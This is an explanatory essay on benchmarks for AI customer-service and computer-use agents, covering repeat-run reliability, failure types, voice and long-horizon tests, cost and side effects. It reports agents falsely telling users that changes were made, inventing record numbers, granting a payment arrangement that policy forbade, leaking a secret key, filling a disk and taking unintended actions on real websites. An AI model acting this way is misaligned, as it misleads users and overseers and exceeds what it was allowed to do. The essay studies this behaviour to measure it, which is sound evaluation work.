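In τ-bench's first results, from 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2 percent of the shop tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25 percent eight times in a row. Yao and colleagues had set the agent's sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's choices nearly repeatable, so much of the variation probably came from changes in the simulated customer's wording.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, August 2026) presents a larger test of the same kind. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks at five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. As in τ-bench, each task has one correct final database. For thirty tasks, the benchmark also checks what the agent tells the user.

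Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking, close the support ticket with the right resolution and mention that the hotel can't guarantee such a room. If the agent says it has added the request but hasn't, the booking's special requests field stays empty and the traveller finds out at check-in.

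Each model made 10,140 attempts, 20 per task, and started each one with a fresh copy of the records. The table shows five of the 18 models.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
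| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

In the published summary, Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.50 percent on one attempt to 47.53 percent on twenty, and Kimi-K3 falls from 57.37 to 17.60 percent. The two falls don't seem to use the same formula. Li, Ko and colleagues say that they average (c/n)^k over tasks, where c is the number of successes in n attempts, because the strict formula gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes and so hardly separates models on difficult tasks. Under their formula, a task with 19 successes out of 20 still adds 0.95^20, or about 0.36. But Opus 5's 47.53 percent is the strict score, with 241 out of 507 tasks solved in all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3's strict score is 68 out of 507, or 13.4 percent, which puts it 34 points behind Opus 5 instead of 30. GPT-5.4's pass^20 also differs between sources, at 30.6 percent in the paper and 25.25 percent on Microsoft's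 page, although the same 128 tasks were solved in all 20 attempts.

### What the shape of the fall reveals

If Opus 5 had a 66.5 percent chance on every task, it would pass a given task twenty times in a row with probability

0.665^20 ≈ 0.0003

At that rate, we wouldn't expect even one of the 507 tasks to have twenty successes, but Opus 5 had 241 such tasks. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks that it nearly always completes. Even with a 90 percent chance of completing a task, a model would succeed in all twenty attempts only 12 percent of the time. GPT-4o's early result in τ-bench shows the same pattern, since a 61.2 percent chance on every task would lead to eight successes out of eight on only 2 percent of tasks. Kimi-K3's successes are also clustered, because equal chances would give it practically no tasks with a perfect record, and it had 68.

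For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, where it equals the average raised to the power k. It is highest when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, where it equals the average and doesn't fall as k increases. A steep fall means that the agent passes many tasks only some of the time.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra gave the same result in all twenty runs on 378 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. When Astra fails a task, it will often fail again on a rerun. Kimi-K3 often succeeds on a later attempt, but someone has to be able to tell that the earlier one failed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a low pass^k next to a high pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration. Kimi-K3, which succeeded at least once on 93.9 percent of the tasks,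 fits that description.

Astra failed all twenty attempts at 147 of the 507 tasks. Some of those tasks could be faulty, but only a few, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 at least once, so it must have passed at least 116 of the 147. Those tasks can therefore be solved, unless the grader wrongly accepted many of Kimi-K3's attempts.

Astra was even more consistent on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), it attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each. It passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never. Five attempts give fewer chances for a stray failure than twenty, so this doesn't show that Astra is more consistent on desktop tasks than on customer support tasks. Other agents vary more. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that pass@3 was often more than 20 points above pass^3 on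 simulated websites and similar tests.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three reasons an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between attempts. An ambiguous instruction, like the τ-bench request to pay with "the credit card", can make even a careful agent fail some attempts.

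Consistency isn't always a sign of skill, either. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on τ-bench's shop tasks. An untrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters passed 7.2 percent of single attempts and still passed 6.1 percent of tasks four times in a row. An agent can pass about 6 percent of the shop tasks by doing nothing, and this model may have passed mostly that way. With reasoning switched on, the much larger Qwen3-32B passed 34.1 percent of single attempts but only 8.2 percent of tasks four times in a row.

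Training can also change an agent's average score and its consistency in opposite directions. Saeidi and colleagues trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on successful attempts and another on successful attempts in which a second model had criticised each action. The copy trained with criticism succeeded on 26.1 percent of single attempts, compared with 27.6 percent for the other copy, but it solved 16.5 percent of tasks four times in a row, compared with 12.2 percent. That four-point gap is only about five tasks, so it is weak evidence for training with criticism.

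Sampling settings also affect pass^k. When Li, Ko and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a separate set of 164 programming problems five times, it returned exactly the same program all five times on 122 of them. They couldn't verify the settings used. If a service returns stored or nearly deterministic output, pass^k rises without any gain in ability.

These figures don't measure how an agent reached its result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separately measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent with a perfect pass^20 could still take two minutes to help one customer and twenty to help the next.

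### Repeats of one task and variants of it

AppWorld's scenario goal completion (SGC) looks like pass^3, since a scenario counts only if the agent completes all three of its tasks. GPT-5.5 had a task score (TGC) of 85.3 percent on the original tasks from which Chen and colleagues built AppWorld-UL. If its failures were independent of one another, it would complete

0.853³ ≈ 0.62

or about 62 percent of the scenarios. It completed 70.6 percent. That suggests clustering, but with 34 scenarios it is the difference between 21 and 24, which chance could easily produce.

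Variants of a task evidently tend to succeed or fail together, as one would expect when they share a template and need much the same program. GPT-4o's task score of 30.2 percent on test-challenge would give about 4 complete scenarios out of 139 if its failures were independent, but the agent completed 18. In AppWorld-UL, also assuming independence, Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the 102 single-problem scenarios would give about 20 complete scenarios, but it completed 37.

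SGC still differs from pass^3, because a scenario's three tasks use different data. Suppose researchers run each task four times. One agent succeeds every time on the first two tasks but never on the third, perhaps because it reads only one page of playlists and the supervisor in the third task has several pages. Another agent succeeds three times on each of the first two tasks and twice on the third, so it can do all three but sometimes fails.

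Both agents succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, but in a single run the first agent never completes the scenario, while the second completes it about 28 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5). A developer would have to teach the first agent to read every page. The second agent can already write a program that works for each supervisor but needs to do so more reliably.

Few AppWorld results include repeated runs of the same tasks, but CANOPY, the small model that Pu and colleagues trained on the benchmark, was run four times. It averaged 66.1 percent on test-challenge. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have failed about 5 or 6 of the 417 tasks in all four runs, but it failed about 73. It could not solve those tasks, or could do so only rarely, so more attempts would have recovered few of them.

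### What failed attempts contain

Counting failures doesn't explain them, so researchers also read the transcripts. Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o attempt at each of the 115 shop tasks. Forty failed, four of them because of a faulty instruction. They sorted the other 36 as follows:

| Error | Share of the 36 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input to a function, or wrong information for the customer | 55% | The agent gives a wrong price, and the customer cancels an order because of it |
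| Wrong decision about what to do | 25% | The agent exchanges one item at once, although the shop allows only one exchange per order |
| Only part of the request done | 19% | The customer wants a wrong address corrected in every order, and the agent stops after checking one |

In more than half of the failures, the agent mostly knew what kind of action to take but got a detail wrong. You can recognise these errors without knowing the shop's policy. Some agents also invented customer, order, product or item numbers. GPT-4o made 0.46 calls per task with a number that didn't exist, and GPT-3.5 made 2.08. Tasks that needed more changes to the database were harder.

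The breakdown has only one attempt per task, so it can't distinguish GPT-4o's consistent errors from its occasional ones. It is also from 2024, and stronger models may fail in other ways.

Chen and colleagues describe five errors by the much newer agents that they tested on AppWorld-UL, where the agent has to get missing facts from its supervisor:

- The agent doesn't notice that anything is missing or impossible, and carries on.
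- It notices the problem but makes up the missing information.
- It asks for help so vaguely that the supervisor can't give a useful answer.
- It gets a useful answer, then forgets something the original instruction required.
- It asks several questions in one message and applies an answer to the wrong one.

They don't report how often each occurs, but the agents' low recall on failed tasks suggests that many failures happen because the agent never obtains the missing fact. Forgotten requirements and mixed-up answers could explain why the Kimi K2.6 agent did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on impossible requests despite having the same recall.

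For Thinkingbox, a program sorted the failures. On average across 14 models, it put 79.9 percent under tool usage, which covers failed calls and unsuccessful searches from which the agent didn't recover. For GPT-6 Astra the share was 97.0 percent. In one failed attempt, a bank employee, Daniel Wright, has been promoted and wants his read-only access to an internal system changed to write access. The agent calls the function that grants access and gets the error "Employee already has access to this application". It should have removed the old access, granted the new one and recorded the change in a support ticket. It does none of this and tells Daniel that it has updated his access.

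Such high shares partly reflect the order of the program's checks. The program gives each failed attempt one label and checks first for an unrecovered tool error, so an attempt with both such an error and an unrelated mistake in the records counts under tool usage. The 10.3 percent of failures labelled as wrong changes to the records includes only those that matched none of the other checks.

One of those wrong changes involved no tool error. Maria Rodriguez is a week late with a $210 insurance payment and asks for an extension. Under the policy, customers in her tier can have two payment arrangements in twelve months. The agent looks up her history, finds that she has already had two, writes this in the support ticket and grants a third.

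### Failed attempts that look finished

Maria's conversation ends politely, with a new due date and a closed ticket. Li, Ko and colleagues measured how common such endings are by collecting 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and checking them for outward signs of completion:

| Sign of completion | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent declared the task finished and left no question open | 84.9% |
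| It had also called a function that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last function result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

If a company counted a request as done whenever the agent declared it finished and had tried to change something, it would accept 64,586 of these failures. The same collection contains 41,827 successful attempts, and even if all of them met the company's test, about 61 percent of the attempts it accepted would be failures. The proportion would be lower for the best models alone, because some of the 12 models rarely complete anything.

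The records showed the problem in almost every case. Of the failed attempts, 77.6 percent had a wrong value in at least one field, 43.3 percent had an extra change or record, and 25.4 percent lacked an expected one. An attempt could have more than one of these faults.

The user may not notice the failure either. In one attempt, a customer asks about the status of a ticket for a parcel that never arrived. The agent finds the ticket and reports its status correctly, and the customer replies, "Thanks, that solves it." But the policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, and the agent changed nothing.

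Thinkingbox grades only the records on 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent that makes the right change but then misinforms the user about it still passes.

### Write errors and the odds of success

If wrong records are what fail an attempt, the actions that change records deserve particular attention. Cuadron and colleagues tried to measure how much more these write actions matter than read actions. They compared attempts at τ-bench tasks with successful reference attempts. For each attempt, let d_w be the difference between its number of write actions and the number in the reference, and d_r the same difference for read actions. They then fitted a logistic regression:

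log(odds of success) = a + b_w × d_w + b_r × d_r

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each extra mismatch in write actions multiplies the odds by e^b_w, and each extra mismatch in read actions multiplies them by e^b_r. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline domain, b_w was −3.32 and b_r was −0.21, so each extra write mismatch cut the odds of success by 96 percent and each extra read mismatch cut them by 19 percent.

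For example, if an attempt has a 75 percent chance of success (odds of 3 to 1), one write mismatch alone lowers that chance to about 11 percent (0.12 to 1). One read mismatch alone lowers it from 75 to about 71 percent (2.43 to 1).

| Model and domain | Cut in odds per write mismatch | Cut in odds per read mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
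| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 9% |
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 55% | 2% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The abstract has them the wrong way round, with 96 percent for retail and 92 percent for the airline.

Cuadron and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from errors in write actions. Final-state grading guarantees much of this result, because a missing or extra booking will nearly always make the final database wrong, while an extra search can't change it. Their regression would show a large gap between write and read actions even if every mistake began with misread information.

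The mismatches are also crude, because they count actions and ignore their contents. An agent that exchanges a lamp for the wrong lamp makes one write, as the reference does, so d_w is zero. Wrong inputs of this kind belong to the largest group in Yao and colleagues' breakdown. An agent that chooses the wrong lamp has first misjudged what it read about the lamps. The error takes effect at the write action, which is a good reason to check there, but the agent may have gone wrong earlier.

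In the same paper, Cuadron and colleagues test a safeguard, called SABER like the paper, that describes each planned write action in plain language and asks the simulated customer to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before the write. Writes make up only 14 to 18 percent of an agent's steps, so checking each one adds little work. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking passed 58.0 percent with neither measure, 68.7 percent with confirmation, 68.0 percent with reminders and 78.7 percent with both. On the corrected retail tasks, either measure alone raised the score from 66.9 percent to just over 80 percent, but using both raised it only to 77.7 percent.

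The gains show that checks before writes can prevent failures, at least for this model. Cuadron and colleagues didn't try the same checks before read actions or at random steps, so the experiment doesn't establish that writes are the best place for them. The simulated customer also has the hidden instruction from which the task writer derived the correct result, so asking it to confirm a booking gives the agent another chance to learn the result the grader checks for. A real customer who is unsure or in a hurry might just say yes.

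## Results on longer tasks, by voice and on live services

τ-bench's customers type their messages and wait for the agent to answer. On the phone, people interrupt, cough and spell out their email addresses over traffic noise. Researchers can test how much this matters because the same tasks, rules and databases work for typed and spoken conversations.

### The same customer-service tasks by phone

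*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 shop, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines, including "um" and "uh", and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud. The customer and the agent exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so they can talk at the same time.

In the clean condition, customers have American accents, call from a quiet place and never interrupt. In the realistic condition, they have various accents, the line is noisy and drops out, and they interrupt, say "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking, or speak to someone else in the room. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

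| Agent | Condition | Shop | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | Text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI | Clean voice | 48 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| OpenAI | Clean voice | 71 | 48 | 28 | 49 |
| Google | Clean voice | 45 | 28 | 20 | 31 |
| xAI | Realistic voice | 39 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| OpenAI | Realistic voice | 45 | 40 | 21 | 35 |
| Google | Realistic voice | 30 | 30 | 18 | 26 |

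The change from text to speech explains only part of the gap between GPT-5, which scores 85 percent, and the voice agents, which score 26 to 38 percent. The voice agents are different models and have to answer within about a second, while GPT-5 can reason at length before each reply. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, averages just three points more than the best voice agent on a clean line. The results vary widely by domain, with xAI's agent scoring 24 points higher than GPT-4.1 in telecom and 28 points lower in the shop.

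The comparison between clean and realistic calls is better controlled because the agent and the tasks stay the same. Google's agent scored 5 points lower under realistic conditions, and the other two scored 12 to 14 points lower. Ray and colleagues also added one difficulty at a time on the shop tasks. Accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other irregular turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4.

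The effect of accents ranged from 1 point for Google's agent to 18 for xAI's. But xAI's agent scored higher with accents, noise and interruptions together (39 percent) than with accents alone (30 percent). Chance probably explains some of this, because a score on 114 shop tasks has a standard error of four to five points. The accents were also synthetic, so these results are only a rough guide to how well the agents would serve real speakers.

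Two people reviewed 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for the first serious error in 77 and the simulated customer in 14. The agents' errors included 29 logical errors, 26 mishearings and 12 fabrications. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any function. The most common obstacle was identifying the customer. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them letter by letter, and they could not do anything else until they had identified the customer.

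The agents would probably be to blame for a smaller share of all failed calls than of those in the study. Ray and colleagues chose tasks that two text models had passed or that most voice agents had passed on a clean line, which leaves out many tasks with a faulty answer key or a customer who can't follow the instruction. The simulated caller is also more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory.

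An agent can complete a task and still be unpleasant to talk to. In realistic calls, xAI's agent interrupted customers 84 times per 100 turns, compared with 21 for Google's and 14 for OpenAI's. Google's agent left almost a third of customer turns unanswered. OpenAI's responded to every turn but also reacted to nearly all the coughs, murmurs and side remarks it should have ignored.

The three voice models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and GPT-5 is older, so the gap may have changed since.

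### Short desktop tasks joined into longer ones

Researchers can also make tasks longer without changing their contents. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins existing tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld into 347 chains of two to four tasks and keeps each task's own grader. Its rules exclude chains in which one task would destroy a file or close a program that a later task needs.

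Agents got a chain's tasks either all in one prompt or one at a time, with a budget of 75 steps per task in both cases:

| Model | Chains completed, one prompt | Chains completed, one at a time | Tasks completed, one prompt | Tasks completed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

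Three of the four models did better when the tasks came one at a time. Part of the gain may come from the grading. The program grades each task as soon as the agent finishes it, instead of grading everything at the end as it does with a single prompt, so an agent that later damages its earlier work doesn't lower its score.

GPT-5.5's 31 percent is about what its success on the individual tasks would predict. If it had an independent 63 percent chance on each task, and chains of two, three and four tasks were equally common, it would complete

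(0.63² + 0.63³ + 0.63⁴) / 3 ≈ 0.27

or 27 percent of the chains. The more surprising result is the 63 percent, because leading agents complete around 80 percent of OSWorld's tasks when they attempt them separately. Working in a long session may make each task harder. But the chains use only 189 of OSWorld's tasks, which may be harder than average, and Siu and colleagues didn't run those same tasks separately for comparison.

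An LLM judge classified 320 of the failed runs. In 60 percent, the agent produced the right kind of file or output but with a wrong value or format. When tasks came one at a time, the agent in 15 percent of the failures took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done.

### Workflows that take people more than an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaces the short tasks of the first OSWorld with 108 long workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for a task in the original.

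In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an outdated web portal. It reads the company's guide, finds the receipts in an email account and the matching charges at a bank, and copies the employee's details from an earlier report. While it is working, a new email changes what the claim should include. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

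The grader checks an average of 27 points in the final state of each workflow and produces two scores. Epoch AI describes these checkpoints as weighted, so with N workflows the scores are

strict = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[workflow i passes every checkpoint]

partial = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if workflow i passes checkpoint j and 0 otherwise, and the weights wᵢⱼ of each workflow add up to 1.

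In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with a strict score of 20.6 percent and a partial score of 54.8 percent. It had scored 83.5 percent on the first OSWorld.

The number of checkpoints explains some of the difference. An agent with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would pass all of them only 25 percent of the time. The strict score is reasonable if one wrong account code would get the claim rejected. The partial score measures progress on tasks the agent fails, but it also gives credit for a claim even when the employee would not get paid.

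Longer workflows were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of those that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Even the scores on the shorter workflows are far below those on the first OSWorld, so length can't be the only cause of the low scores.

The new benchmark differs in many other ways, including its 31 simulated websites, specialized programs for music, video and engineering, and messages that arrive during the work. Six workflows test whether the agent asks the user when it should, a requirement that nearly halved GPT-5.5's score in AppWorld-UL. In another workflow, an advertisement that a person would easily close keeps moving across a hotel booking page. The agent clicks where the close button appeared in its screenshot, but the advertisement has already moved.

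Agents also failed at the same workflow in different ways. One workflow required them to add approved purchases to a workbook while new messages changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval.

### Newer scores on changing versions

Agents have improved quickly since June, though the scores come from different versions of the test. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Muse Spark 1.3 with a strict score of 32.0 percent. Anthropic reported 41.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, using modified tasks and grading.

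On the newer OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November, gives these partial scores for the set of tasks that work offline:

| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Moving from OSWorld 2.0 to 2.1 accounts for some of the increase. On OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra had 72.6 percent on the offline tasks, so both gained six or seven points without any change in the model. But the best partial score rose by much more, from 54.8 to 89.3 percent in about five months. The page doesn't list strict scores for OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.1 left more than half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows unfinished despite its high partial score, so Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3 percent doesn't mean it finishes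 nine workflows out of ten.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. Claude Opus 5 has a strict score of 31.4 percent in a run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, and 39.6 percent in Anthropic's results, which the software company Vellum reproduces. In the same results, Claude Fable 5 has a strict score of 36.1 percent. It scored 86.0 percent on the first OSWorld, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), so a large gap between short and long tasks remained in August.

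The scaffold and the grader can also differ between runs. In the benchmark's own runs, agents work through the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates the user and judges results a program can't check, such as whether an email suits the occasion. These judgments make up 11.5 percent of the score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line as well as the screen, and uses Qwen3.7-Plus as agent, user and judge. A model that judges its own work may overlook errors that another model would catch.

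### Cost, time and useful calls

An agent that completes more tasks isn't necessarily the cheaper one to use. In the June results, an attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 workflow cost about $72 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $26 with GPT-5.5. Dividing by the strict scores gives the average cost of each finished workflow:

- **Claude Opus 4.8:** $72.40 / 0.206 ≈ $351
- **GPT-5.5:** $25.50 / 0.130 ≈ $196

GPT-5.5 cost less per finished workflow but finished fewer workflows. These figures leave out the cost of finding and repairing failed attempts.

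In OpenAI's simulations of response times on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per workflow and earned a partial score of 72.6 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent.

Such totals don't show which parts of an agent's work were useful. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this with TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. They ran 27 models with the same scaffold and the same 27 tools.

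People first solved each task independently. From their solutions, the researchers built an *evidence graph*, a diagram of the facts and intermediate results that support the answer. For an expense audit, these might include the amount on a receipt and the limit in the company's policy. A program then counts a call as useful if it establishes something in the graph for the first time, or if its output leads to a call that does. The *effective interaction rate* is

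EIR = average over completed tasks of U / T

where U is the number of useful calls and T the number of all calls except the final submission. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both found the right answer. Two of Sol's three calls were useful, compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen.

The benchmark has 148 routine tasks, in which the agent applies given rules, and 43 strategy tasks, in which it has to work out something unstated, such as which holidays explain the hours in a spreadsheet. These are some of the results:

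| Model and tasks | Tasks completed | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Effective interaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, strategy | 65.1% | 26.2 | 934,000 | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, strategy | 65.1% | 62.4 | 4,850,000 | 33.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, routine | 93.2% | 14.7 | 331,000 | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, routine | 93.2% | 18.6 | 224,000 | 72.1% |

Astra and Kimi completed the same number of strategy tasks, so a completion score would rank them equal, but Kimi used more than five times as many tokens. On routine tasks, Terra made more calls than Astra but used fewer tokens, because it sent more of its calls together and so needed fewer rounds. In an audit of 32 receipts, Terra read them all in two rounds and finished in nine, while DeepSeek took 58 rounds to reach the same result.

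The new measure also has flaws. It gives no direct credit for rechecking a fact, so an agent that rereads a blurred receipt before approving a payment looks less efficient than one that relies on its first reading. The graph may also omit a sensible approach that none of the human solvers tried. And because the rate covers only completed tasks, a model that completes only the easier ones may look efficient. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare pairs of models on tasks that both completed. On 158 such tasks, Astra averaged 15.2 calls and Terra 18.9.

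### Actions that a closed simulator does not record

Completion and efficiency scores can fail to reflect harm an agent causes during a task. *OSWorld 2.0* separately checks some of its workflows for side effects. One agent uploaded a software project but included a file containing a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

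The researchers also reviewed 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, for example by reading an application's hidden data through the browser. Such a shortcut may be harmless, and in AppWorld agents are supposed to use APIs instead of a user interface. But its acceptability can't be judged from the final result alone, because it depends on what the user and the service allow.

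An agent's shortcuts on real services can affect people outside the test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In response, the company suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

A pass or fail in AppWorld or τ-bench can't measure this behaviour. Suppose we divide everything an agent could change into two parts,

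s = (s_sim, s_out)

where s_sim is the simulated apps' databases and s_out is everything else. Final-state grading compares only s_sim. An agent with internet access could complete a task perfectly and also submit a form on a real website, and its grade would be the same. In a properly closed simulator, s_out can't change at all, so the agent never gets the chance to misbehave there. Its clean record reflects the walls around it as much as its own restraint.

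AppWorld's original tasks also reward persistence, but on a real website an error message or a blocked page may mean that the agent should stop. Benchmark builders could simulate such restrictions and grade whether the agent respects them, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* does with forbidden functions. The test would cover only the restrictions they thought to include.

Rare actions are hard to detect even when the grader looks for them. If an agent did something harmful in one task out of 200, the chance of seeing no such action in a single run of AppWorld's 585 test tasks would be

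0.995^585 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. At the same rate, a company whose agent handled 10,000 requests a day would have about 50 harmful actions every day.
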